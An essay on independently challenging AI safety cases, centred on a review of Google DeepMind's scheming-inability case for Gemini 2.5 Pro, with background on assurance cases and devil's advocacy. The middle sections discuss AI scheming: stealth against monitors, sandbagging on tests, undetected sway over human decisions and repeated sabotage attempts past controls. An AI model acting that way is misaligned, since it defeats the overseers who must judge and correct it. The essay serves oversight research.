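# Adversarial and independent challenge of AI developers' safety claims

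## What is the difference between checking a safety claim and challenging it?

In an independent challenge of a safety claim, someone other than the claim's author is assigned to find reasons it may be false or unsupported. Governments use forms of this review before they license nuclear reactors, and armies use other forms before they commit to a plan. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, now write arguments that their models are safe enough to release, but outsiders have few established ways to contest those arguments.

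Such reviews usually examine a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes how engineers came to write them. Early safety rules were based on past accidents and required specific methods, such as drilling rivet holes rather than punching them. Such rules work well while new machines resemble old ones. With a safety case, the developer can choose its own methods but has to explain why they are enough.

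Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Standards for railways and cars also require them, according to *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015). By the time Feakins and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had put safety cases into their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute had made them a research agenda.

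### A footbridge

Suppose a builder claims that a new footbridge is safe for a crowd of 400 people. That claim depends on smaller ones: the steel can bear the weight, the welds are sound, and the foundations will not shift. The evidence is what people measured or observed, such as a load test with sandbags, X-rays of the welds and a soil survey. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the smaller claims, and from those to the main claim. It also depends on the easily missed assumption that weight, welds and foundations are the only things that could bring the bridge down.

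A checker asks whether the load test took place, whether the sandbags weighed what the report states, and whether the figures in the builder's file match the laboratory's. The report can pass all these checks even if the bridge is dangerous. A challenger starts by asking how the bridge could fail with 400 people on it. If the crowd falls into step, the deck may sway, and a test with stationary sandbags would not reveal this, however accurately they were weighed. Safety engineers call this kind of objection a defeater, a specific doubt that breaks a step of the argument unless someone can answer it.

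A checker examines whether the developer followed its stated procedure and reported its evidence correctly, while a challenger looks for reasons why the safety claim may be false or unsupported. Challenge does not replace checking, because even a brilliant challenger will fail when working from forged weld certificates, and a checker is needed to find the forgery.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides outside assessments of AI models along a different line. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine how the developer did its own assessment and whether the conclusions have good support. In a robustness assessment, they bring methods of their own, which may include adversarial testing, where they try to get round a model's safeguards as a malicious user would. (The Forum also lists "supplementation", in which outsiders lend the developer expertise or hands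 that it lacks. This has little to do with judging claims.)

The Forum's categories of confirmation and robustness don't match checking and challenge well, because the Forum sorts assessments by whose method the assessor uses, not by what the assessor is trying to find out. Rerunning a developer's tests with identical prompts and scoring is checking, and the Forum classes it as confirmation. But it also classes the review of safety cases as confirmation, even though the reviewers it describes challenge the written argument by looking for circular reasoning, selective use of supportive data, and absence of evidence treated as evidence of absence. An assessor can also use an independent method without challenging the claim. An engineer who recalculates the footbridge's strength with different software still has not asked whether it sways.

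The Forum acknowledges that reviewers who work only from documents and cannot test the system will not match a dedicated adversarial exercise at finding new ways past the system's safeguards.

### Why an author's own case tends to confirm itself

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes, and to interpret ambiguous information as support. Safety cases are inherently exposed to it because, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) observe in *Assurance 2.0*, the people who write them are building support for the system. Even an honest builder who sets out to show that a bridge is safe will naturally commission tests that a safe bridge passes, but an unsafe bridge may pass them too.

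Bloomfield and Rushby make this exact with a measure due to Kemeny and Oppenheim. Let *p* be the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *q* the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The weight of the evidence is then

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for evidence that would have turned up either way, and negative for evidence against the claim. Some invented numbers for the footbridge illustrate this, where the claim is that the bridge is safe for a walking crowd. If a safe bridge passes the sandbag test 99 times in 100, and a bridge that sways dangerously passes it 95 times in 100, the weight of a pass is 0.04 divided by 1.94, or about 0.02. If volunteers march across instead, and a safe bridge passes 95 times in 100 but a swaying one only 10 times, the weight of a pass is 0.85 divided by 1.05, or about 0.81. Both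 results look good in the builder's file, and only someone who considers how an unsafe bridge would perform can see that the second is much stronger evidence.

In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby would use a rough judgment of low, medium or high instead of numbers. Their example is a software "oracle", which testers use to decide whether a test result is correct. Its developers cite its good performance on the previous version of the system as evidence that it is sound. A critic might ask whether the requirements have changed since then. If they have, the old results provide no evidence about the changed parts.

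According to research Hobbs reports, producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss several other objections to safety cases as resting on false premises, but they consider this one credible. Rushby observes that motivated outsiders are good at criticising other people's arguments, and he thinks the best remedy is vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view. His largest worry is that a custom safety case may have no critical readers beyond its developers and the regulator, whereas a guideline that serves a whole industry has had many.

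### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT who works on the safety of software-intensive systems, draws a harsher conclusion. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses the term "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe, and she objects to that one-sidedness. She argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people can always find some argument and some evidence that a system is safe, whether it is or not. People who set out to prove safety will find what they are looking for. She therefore wants certifiers to stop relying on arguments for safety, and wants analysts to search for ways a system can do harm.

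Leveson's example is an American missile defence system. A "non-advocate" team, with no brief to defend the design, looked for ways the system might launch a missile inadvertently. Using a technique Leveson developed, the analysts mapped who or what controlled each part of the system, worked out what each controller must never do, and then looked for sequences of events in which it would do it anyway. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as its designers intended, and the danger came from a case the software did not cover or an obscure timing problem. Leveson is describing her own method, and she does not compare its results with what a hostile reader of an ordinary safety case would have found. Her example does show how a system can be dangerous even when the evidence about each of its parts is good.

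Her argument also concerns the reader of the safety case. Andrew Rae summarised it in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on an engineers' mailing list: a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people who present the evidence, when the regulator ought to be playing an adversarial role. This seems the more serious charge, because a hostile reader can limit the harm a biased author does, but if both share the same blind spot, nobody will ask about the walking crowd.

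Some practitioners doubt that confirmation bias matters much. White (2014), who had written several safety cases, grants in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that one begins with the intention of arguing for safety, but replies that one can claim only what the evidence supports. His reply holds for the evidence already collected, but a safety case can still omit a test that nobody thought to run. In the same thread that carried Rae's summary, Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aviation designs on the authorities' behalf do not suffer badly from it. (He asked this before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which made delegated approval look worse.) He also knew of companies that present the same case for the same equipment to aviation certifiers and to safety-case regulators, and in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* he reported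 no systematic bias among the assessors he respected. These are the impressions of experienced people, but they are weaker evidence because biased assessors cannot be relied on to notice their own bias.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped to run the British offshore safety regime after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and to design the Australian one, gives a better answer in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts the point about bias and says it is why both countries put so much weight on rigorous challenge by a competent, well-paid regulator. He thinks Leveson relies too heavily on the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that exploded in mid-air, which he regards as a seriously flawed example. He also disputes her statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He writes that she gives no source for it and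 that the published North Sea figures do not support it. The series he cites starts only in the late 1990s, several years after the regime did, so it cannot be used to compare the periods before and after the regime began. Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that there are few rigorous studies of whether safety cases work, and that major disasters are too rare to separate the effect of the safety case from other factors.

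He concedes a good deal in his defence, because it depends on a regulator willing to doubt what the document claims. It would not reassure a country that had safety cases but a timid regulator.

Other defenders want the document itself to address doubts as well. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that a good safety case must also consider why the system may be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby turn this into a procedure, in which the people writing the case search for doubts from the start of development and record how they resolved each one. They propose this partly because outside reviewers tend to be involved only occasionally and near the end. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they therefore make "dialectical examination", the back-and-forth of objection and reply, one of the ways to judge how much confidence a case deserves.

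Much then depends on how well a developer runs the process. Feakins and colleagues at York, one of the places where modern safety-case methods developed, warn of "paper safety", in which the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to rubber-stamp a decision. They think frontier AI is at risk of this, and that too much work on AI safety cases infers that a model is safe to deploy because the developer tested it and found no problem. An aircraft is safe because of the engineering decisions its makers took throughout its development, rather than because the test planes did not crash.

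Leveson and her critics still disagree about whether a hostile reviewer does better by reading the author's argument first. Rushby gives a reason for reading it, which is that when an author states that certain hazards are the only ones that matter, reviewers know exactly what to challenge. In the footbridge example, the author assumes that only weight, welds and foundations count, so reviewers can look for something else that might matter. But a reviewer who starts from the builder's list may never think beyond it. Both effects are probably real, and a reviewer could partly guard against the second by writing down possible failures before reading the argument.

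### Independent in what way?

A reviewer who depends on the developer will find it hard to keep up a hostile frame of mind, and that dependence can take several forms. Independence of employment means that the developer cannot dismiss or promote the reviewer. Financial independence means that the reviewer's income does not depend on the developer's goodwill. A firm of bridge inspectors may share no employees with the builder and still hope for the builder's next contract. Independence of information means that the reviewer can get the facts without the developer selecting them. For the footbridge, that would mean seeing the X-ray plates themselves or having permission to drill a fresh soil sample. Independence of method means that the reviewer can choose the tests.

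The Frontier Model Forum names "independence of judgment" as a mark of an effective assessment. Independent judgment is better seen as the result that the other kinds of independence are meant to secure.

They are hard to have all at once. The builder's own welder knows which joint went badly but could lose their job for mentioning it. A university laboratory with no ties to the builder can speak freely but knows only what the builder chooses to publish. This information gap is especially wide for AI models. The Forum notes that internal teams know their systems deeply, while an outsider who wants to replicate a test may need a near-identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often difficult to obtain. Developers also have a good reason to withhold details of their safeguards, because those details would help an attacker.

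### Four questions to ask of any challenge

A developer can ignore even a fully independent reviewer, so whether a challenge changes anything depends on the procedure around it. Procedures differ mostly in who challenges, what they may see, whether the developer must answer, and who decides. In the voluntary assessments that the Forum describes, the developer engages the assessor, the timing and depth of the assessment depend on the test, and the developer makes the decision, informed by the assessor's recommendations.

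Other arrangements differ in who makes the challenge, what they can see, and what happens to their objections. A red team is a group that an organisation assigns to find how its system or plan fails. The organisation decides how much access the team gets and what to do about its findings. An assigned dissenter, or devil's advocate, argues against a proposal from inside the group considering it and sees what the group sees, but colleagues make the decision and may not feel bound to reply. An intervenor is an outsider whom a licensing board admits as a party to a case. Intervenors have rights to certain documents, and the applicant must answer their accepted objections before the board rules on them. An advisory committee is a standing group of outside experts that reads the file, questions the applicant and the agency's staff, and gives the agency an opinion, which the agency can usually decline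 to follow. In public comment, anybody can write in about a proposal, working mostly from what the agency has published, and the agency must answer the significant points before it decides.

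## How is a safety argument taken apart?

Reviewers looking for defeaters first have to see how the argument fits together, so they often redraw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Engineers call this layout Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

Drawing the argument as a tree exposes premises that the author never wrote down. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives an invented example of a developer that claims it would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline. The developer supports this with three smaller claims about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and running an emergency protocol. All three could be true and the shutdown could still take nine days, because the seven-day total assumes that each stage starts as soon as the last one ends.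 Once the author writes that premise down as a "side claim", a reviewer can question it, for example by asking whether the emergency protocol would start immediately if the team finished its revision on a Friday night.

Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to add side claims until every step is deductive, meaning that the lower claims guarantee the higher one rather than merely suggest it. Anyone who doubts the higher claim must then doubt at least one of the lower claims.

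### Kinds of defeater

A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim. An inspector who finds a crack in a weld rebuts the footbridge builder's claim that the welds are sound. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. Genuine, clean X-rays of the welds reveal little about their current condition if the builder took them before trucks carried the sections to the site over bad roads. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds undermining defeaters, which challenge the evidence itself, for example because the X-ray machine was faulty. Bloomfield and Rushby use only the first two terms and count inadequate evidence as undercutting.

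The kind of defeater affects what the builder has to do next. The builder has to repair a cracked weld, but if the X-rays are out of date, the builder has to take new ones, which may well show no defects. A reviewer who has only undercut a claim has therefore not shown that the bridge is dangerous.

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, has three stages. The developer first builds the positive case for the system. The second stage, the negative case, is a search for defeaters, or objections to the case. Somebody must defeat each one, either by showing on closer analysis that it fails or by changing the system or the argument so that it no longer applies. In the third stage, somebody decides whether the residual doubt is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case "indefeasible" when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. This does not require certainty. For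 example, a builder may leave a bridge vulnerable to an earthquake larger than any on record, provided that the case states this risk and somebody has consciously accepted it. A case does not meet the standard if there may be doubts that nobody has looked for.

The defeaters and their answers stay in the file as part of the case, so a developer can pad it. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score, written *x*|*y*, in which *y* is the number of defeaters in the argument and *x* is the number resolved. A developer with two serious doubts outstanding might score 18|20. If it then adds eighty weak objections and answers them all, it scores 98|100 with the same two doubts outstanding. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes that developers record the rationale, assumptions and severity of each one. It describes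 this record as most important when a developer dismisses a defeater, because reviewers can then audit the reasoning.

### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It dealt with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. According to the first branch of the argument, a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had two abilities. One was stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the best humans. The other was at least basic situational awareness, meaning that the model knows what it is and where it is running, and can use that knowledge. According to the second branch, tests showed that Gemini did not have both. With *H* for the ability to cause severe harm, *S* for sufficient stealth and *A*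 for sufficient awareness, the argument is

$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

The argument's logic is valid, so a challenger has to attack its premises. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call this type of reasoning an inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.

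*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review in which six reviewers, following Leveson, set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total by their estimate. They had backgrounds in safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, although for some this was their first work on safety cases. One of them was Robin Bloomfield, so the review is not an independent trial of Assurance 2.0.

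The reviewers had little contact with the developer, Google DeepMind, unlike METR, an AI evaluation organisation that has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Phuong clarified the main claim before the project began, and Google DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review includes no reply from the company.

The reviewers began with background reading on the method. To avoid groupthink, each then read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. Next they examined its scope and purpose, asked what decision it was meant to support, and checked its structure and logic. They built a model of the system and worked out for themselves how it could cause severe harm. After that, some weighed the evidence while others attacked the theory behind the argument. They wrote the counter-cases last.

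Much of this work involved filling in what the developer had not published. The safety case did not specify whether "AI model" meant the bare language model or also the memory, tools and monitors around it, so the reviewers drew up a system of eleven components. It also did not make clear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or within all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers write that closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing material before spending more time on it. Instead, they spent a good deal of their four person-months on reconstruction and completed only one round of objections.

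It is hard to tell how much the structured method added, because the reviewers' first unaided readings had together already raised many of the concerns that the later steps developed. Reviewers with more relevant experience spotted more of them. Some points from those first readings were later lost. One was that the case is presented as an inability argument but relies on human oversight, which in Clymer and colleagues' scheme makes it partly a control argument, which holds only while particular safeguards work.

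The reviewers published a list of twenty defeaters and marked ten that Google DeepMind had already raised. The company called those ten important but said that the case would hold for the near future anyway. The reviewers object that it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable, which leaves the case unfinished under Assurance 2.0.

### Do accidents refute a claim about sabotage?

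Google DeepMind set the threshold at top human-level stealth by analogy with its employees. It argued that ordinary oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill to do so. The diagram of the argument gives this claim without qualification, as "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", and lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence. Barrett and colleagues looked for both and found only a short paragraph stating the analogy.

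They then looked for cases that would rebut the claim. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases a single change got past ordinary controls, without any skill at concealment, and reached a system where it could do enormous damage.

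Because Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the financial threshold. The CrowdStrike outage probably qualifies, but the reviewers put the loss at $2 billion or more for Britain alone, citing an estimate that gives only a maximum, that the outage could cost the country up to £2.3 billion.

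A bigger difficulty is that both events were accidents. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had deliberately made its main claim broad, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. An accident counts fully against that claim, because people under ordinary oversight did cause severe harm, and the claim doesn't depend on what they intended.

Accidents are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a schemer would need top human-level stealth. They show that a harmful change can get through, but not how often a deliberate attempt would succeed. Suppose a company's controls catch 999 of every 1,000 dangerous changes. If its staff make enough honest mistakes, one will eventually cause a disaster, but a saboteur with a single attempt would almost certainly fail. The saboteur would also have to work out which change would cause a disaster.

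An AI model might get far more than one attempt. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of getting past the controls, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries would be about 63%, and overseers might mistake the failures for ordinary bugs. Google DeepMind had itself noted that AI agents may have more opportunities than people to cause harm and so need less stealth. The accidents therefore weaken the narrow premise, but settling it would require measuring how much stealth an agent needs when it can try often, which neither side did.

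A deliberate deception would have made a better counter-example. The reviewers mention one in an appendix, the case of a trader at the French bank Société Générale who hid enormous unauthorised positions from the bank's controls. They count it as harm done without covert behaviour at the level of the most capable humans. Google DeepMind could answer that a man who fooled a major bank's controls was the sort of exceptional employee it had in mind.

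### Grading the tests

The second premise depended on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The reviewers judged how much more likely the results would be if each claim were true than if it were false, and graded this on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the broad claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. The awareness tests likewise gave moderate support to the claim about the behaviours measured and weak support to the claim about basic awareness in deployment.

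Most of the evidence about Gemini's stealth came from two of the five tests. One required the model to cover its tracks through several steps, and the other required it to phrase prohibited content so that an active monitor would miss it. A stealthy model should have done better at both than Gemini did. A third test involved long-term strategic rule-breaking, but a model could fail it through poor planning alone. The reviewers were less consistent about the remaining two tests. In one appendix, they describe them as weak evidence about stealth, with several possible explanations for the results. In another, they describe them as weak evidence *against* Google DeepMind's claim.

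The reviewers counted the eleven awareness tests as only about three distinct tests, because nine of them required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. Counting all eleven separately would overstate the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without awareness is twice as likely to fail each test as a model with it. Eleven independent failures would then favour "no awareness" by 2 to the power of 11, or 2,048 to 1, while three would favour it by only 8 to 1.

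Nearly all the tests also examined the model on its own and in a single session. A deployed agent may have memory, tools and instructions that supply knowledge the model lacks on its own. For instance, someone could include the relevant facts in a prompt.

The two reviewers who did this grading valued being forced to look at the evidence from different angles, but said that the outputs "were not directly useful", and they recommend it only if time permits. They gave no numerical scores in their main findings because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the real dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. These problems weaken the case for calculating scores with the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure. The discovery about the nine similar tests was probably more useful than any score, and a reviewer could have made it by reading the test descriptions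 closely.

### Research paper or release decision?

The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as a research exercise. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cites the safety case, and Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), lists deceptive alignment among the dangerous capabilities the company evaluated under its Frontier Safety Framework. But a later version of that framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory.

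Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was research, some of their objections are much weaker. For example, they object that it lacks a structured log of hazards and numerical targets for reducing risk, which few people would expect in a research paper. Their objections to the employee analogy and the repetitive tests hold whether or not the case was research.

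The review would also have come too late to affect a release. Google DeepMind's argument covered only the model's immediate successors within four months, and the review appeared eleven months after the argument.

### The counter-case as a document

A list of defeaters can leave a decision-maker unsure which of them matter. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a "countercase", an assurance case for the opposite of the main claim. They suggested giving the job to a separate team, which might raise objections the original authors would not expect. However, a team that worked in complete isolation might attack things the original argument never relied on. The team could start by reversing the original claims, so that if the builder claims the foundations will not shift, the team looks for evidence that they might. Because the safety case has to hold at every point, the countercase needs only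 one strong defeater.

Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases, taking up the idea from a guide to review and challenge that Bloomfield and two co-authors published the same year. They tried to show only that the safety case had not justified its conclusion, which is easier than showing that its main claim was false and severe harm would occur.

The first counter-case is against relying on tests. Gemini might have deliberately underperformed on them (sandbagging), and Google DeepMind offered no argument to rule this out. Clymer and colleagues' standard inability argument addresses this problem by having the developer train the model on the test tasks and show that the training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has. Barrett and colleagues add that safety-critical industries may require failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can establish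 by testing a system from the outside.

The second concerns human oversight. Google DeepMind did not specify who reviews the model's work or who can stop it. People tire of alerts and come to trust machines too much, and in the company's own tests, models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. Oversight may also weaken if AI systems help write the software that later monitors them.

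The third argues that test results cannot justify deployment without evidence about the organisation. Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next, and the company might relax its controls under commercial pressure.

Some of these counter-cases are more informative about Gemini than others. Almost any AI safety case built on testing would fail the one-in-a-billion standard, and the third counter-case would apply to most published arguments about AI models, whether or not the model was dangerous. By the reviewers' own test of evidence, such objections do little to distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. They are still reasons not to rely on this kind of argument for a high-stakes release, and the reviewers accept that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to Google DeepMind. The objections about sandbagging and the narrow awareness tests are more specific,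 and Google DeepMind could act on them.

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues recommended that companies and regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, effectively putting advanced AI systems "on trial". According to Feakins and colleagues, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute soon used components of Clymer and colleagues' safety case framework in templates for safety arguments, including one for arguing that an AI system can't carry out cyberattacks.

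One problem with the courtroom comparison is that in a criminal trial the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If regulators applied that rule to AI, a developer could release a model whenever its challengers failed to prove it dangerous, but a safety case is meant to make the developer prove that the model is safe. The counter-cases against Google DeepMind keep the burden of proof on the developer. Six part-time reviewers wrote them from a published paper, whereas proving that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm would have required access to the model, and might have been impossible even then.

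## Do assigned devil's advocates and red teams improve decisions?

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case were assigned the position that the system was not safe to deploy. Researchers in psychology and management have tested for decades whether such assignments improve decisions. Most of their experiments put a critic into a small group working on a business problem, and whether the critic helps depends largely on what the researchers compare the critic with.

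### Compared with easy agreement

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for small groups to make business strategy decisions. In the consensus groups, members talked until they agreed. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members drew up a plan and the other half attacked it, until both halves could accept a revised version. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the other half also built a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the two halves then debated both plans. Both adversarial methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily.

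*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) used new data to explain the advantage of structured conflict over consensus. Groups that argued produced better recommendations than their members' average, while consensus groups did not. This suggests that structured conflict brings out knowledge that people keep to themselves when a discussion is going smoothly. Beating the average is a modest standard, though, because a group can do so and still do worse than its best member.

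It is less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, found that in a planning task with 25 groups, devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments supported devil's advocacy more clearly than dialectical inquiry. A later paper by Valacich and Schwenk, *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, summarized the earlier research as showing that both methods beat working from an expert's advice alone.

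### Compared with real disagreement

At Berkeley, the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an assigned critic works as well as a person who sincerely disagrees. She describes the first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. All of them favoured a low sum, as Nemeth expected from earlier tests. They did not know that the messages they saw from the rest of the group were scripted. Some participants saw only agreement. Others saw identical arguments for high compensation from one person, who either believed them or had been asked by the experimenter to play devil's advocate.

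Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more in defence of their original position. Nemeth concludes that the technique seems to do the reverse of what its users want. But she describes a difference between a devil's advocate and a sincere dissenter. Showing that an advocate makes a majority more committed to its position requires a comparison with no dissent at all.

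A second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) varied what participants knew about the advocate's own opinion. An accomplice typed the same prepared comments through eight rounds of discussion of a management problem. The advocate's opinion was unknown in one version, known to oppose the assigned position in another, and known to match it in a third. Participants who heard from a sincere dissenter then proposed more and better solutions than those who heard from any of the three advocates. Even the advocate known to believe the assigned position did no better than the other two, so the experimenter's request to argue it was apparently enough to remove the benefit.

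Nemeth's explanation is that people have less reason to engage with someone who is playing a part, because they can't persuade that person to change position. In an interview, Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she adds that a majority gets its power from unanimity, and that a single challenger can free others to speak even if the challenger is wrong. An assigned critic may not have this effect, because colleagues who know about the assignment can still think of themselves as unanimous.

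Advocates outside the laboratory may also be less forceful than Nemeth's script. According to *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, they often fail to press the case because they have little to gain from it. But a real advocate can answer replies and follow up on weak ones.

Experiments with unscripted disagreement support Nemeth's result. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everybody initially favoured the same option, and in others one member differed. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than the assigned role to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they favoured.

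Assigned and sincere dissent may also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups divide money between two alternatives over several decisions. Groups became less inclined to stick with a losing choice when their members disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. Perhaps the role made existing disagreements easier to voice.

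Even sincere dissent needs some organisation. In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues tested twelve groups of four students in each of four conditions. Dissent helped groups distinguish different perspectives, but it was reviewing the discussion step by step that helped them combine those perspectives. Conflict also has a drawback. *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996), a study of top management teams, found that conflict had contradictory effects on the quality of decisions and on whether members accepted them.

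### The Israeli review unit

These experiments tested critics inside small groups for short periods, but governments have tried more permanent arrangements. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack that its intelligence service had considered unlikely. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, recommended a unit to challenge the service's assessments, and the army created one. According to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, the unit later shrank to a handful of staff.

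In September 2023, the prevailing assessment was that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet. The head of the Israeli military's Devil's Advocate Unit disagreed. In papers sent to army and government decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and at two intelligence meetings, he argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. Hamas attacked on 7 October and killed about 1,200 people. This chronology comes from The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relies on a television report about a letter the officer wrote after the attack. The Cipher Brief also describes the two papers and reports that senior officials ignored both.

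A warning from an office that exists to disagree is weak evidence if the office would have written it anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an office sends an alarming paper before every attack but also in 90% of quiet periods. By the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, the weight of its warning is 0.10 divided by 1.90, or about 0.05. If the office were free to agree with the consensus, and warned before 60% of attacks but in only 10% of quiet periods, the weight would be 0.50 divided by 0.70, or about 0.71. Judging the Israeli unit fairly, or blaming its label, would require knowing how often it had raised false alarms.

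But the label can't be the whole explanation, because Israeli officials ignored sincere warnings too. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses write that junior analysts and border sentries repeatedly raised the alarm before the attack. Ynetnews reported that a committee led by the retired general Sami Turgeman later reviewed 25 internal army investigations and found long-standing structural, cultural and intelligence failures. NASA managers have also set aside doubts that their own engineers plainly held. Nemeth's experiments suggest that a sincere dissenter makes other people think harder, but her participants had to read what the dissenter wrote, while a general can leave a warning unread.

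The unit's argument was also hard to act on. By his own summary, the officer gave reasons why Hamas might want a confrontation, but no date or method of attack. A rule requiring his superiors to answer him in writing would at least have made them state their evidence that Hamas still wanted quiet, and what they would expect to see if it did not.

### Team B

The outsiders who challenged American estimates of Soviet nuclear forces in 1976 easily got attention. They had access to secret data and the backing of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers. The Board thought the National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence agencies' joint forecasts, were too complacent.

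The Board had some reason to think so. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the agencies forecast in 1964 that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. (A few years earlier they had erred much further in the other direction, forecasting up to 500 missiles for mid-1961, when the Soviet Union had four.) William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, turned down the Board's first proposal for a rival analysis, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to one.

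Two of the three outside panels dealt with technical questions, missile accuracy and air defence. The third, under the Harvard professor Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet objectives and wrote the report usually meant by "Team B", the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976). In it, the members acknowledge that the organisers deliberately chose people known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. Their task was to find out whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates suggested. They had twelve weeks, which they considered too short. They concluded that Soviet leaders sought superiority and seemed to believe they could fight and win a nuclear war.

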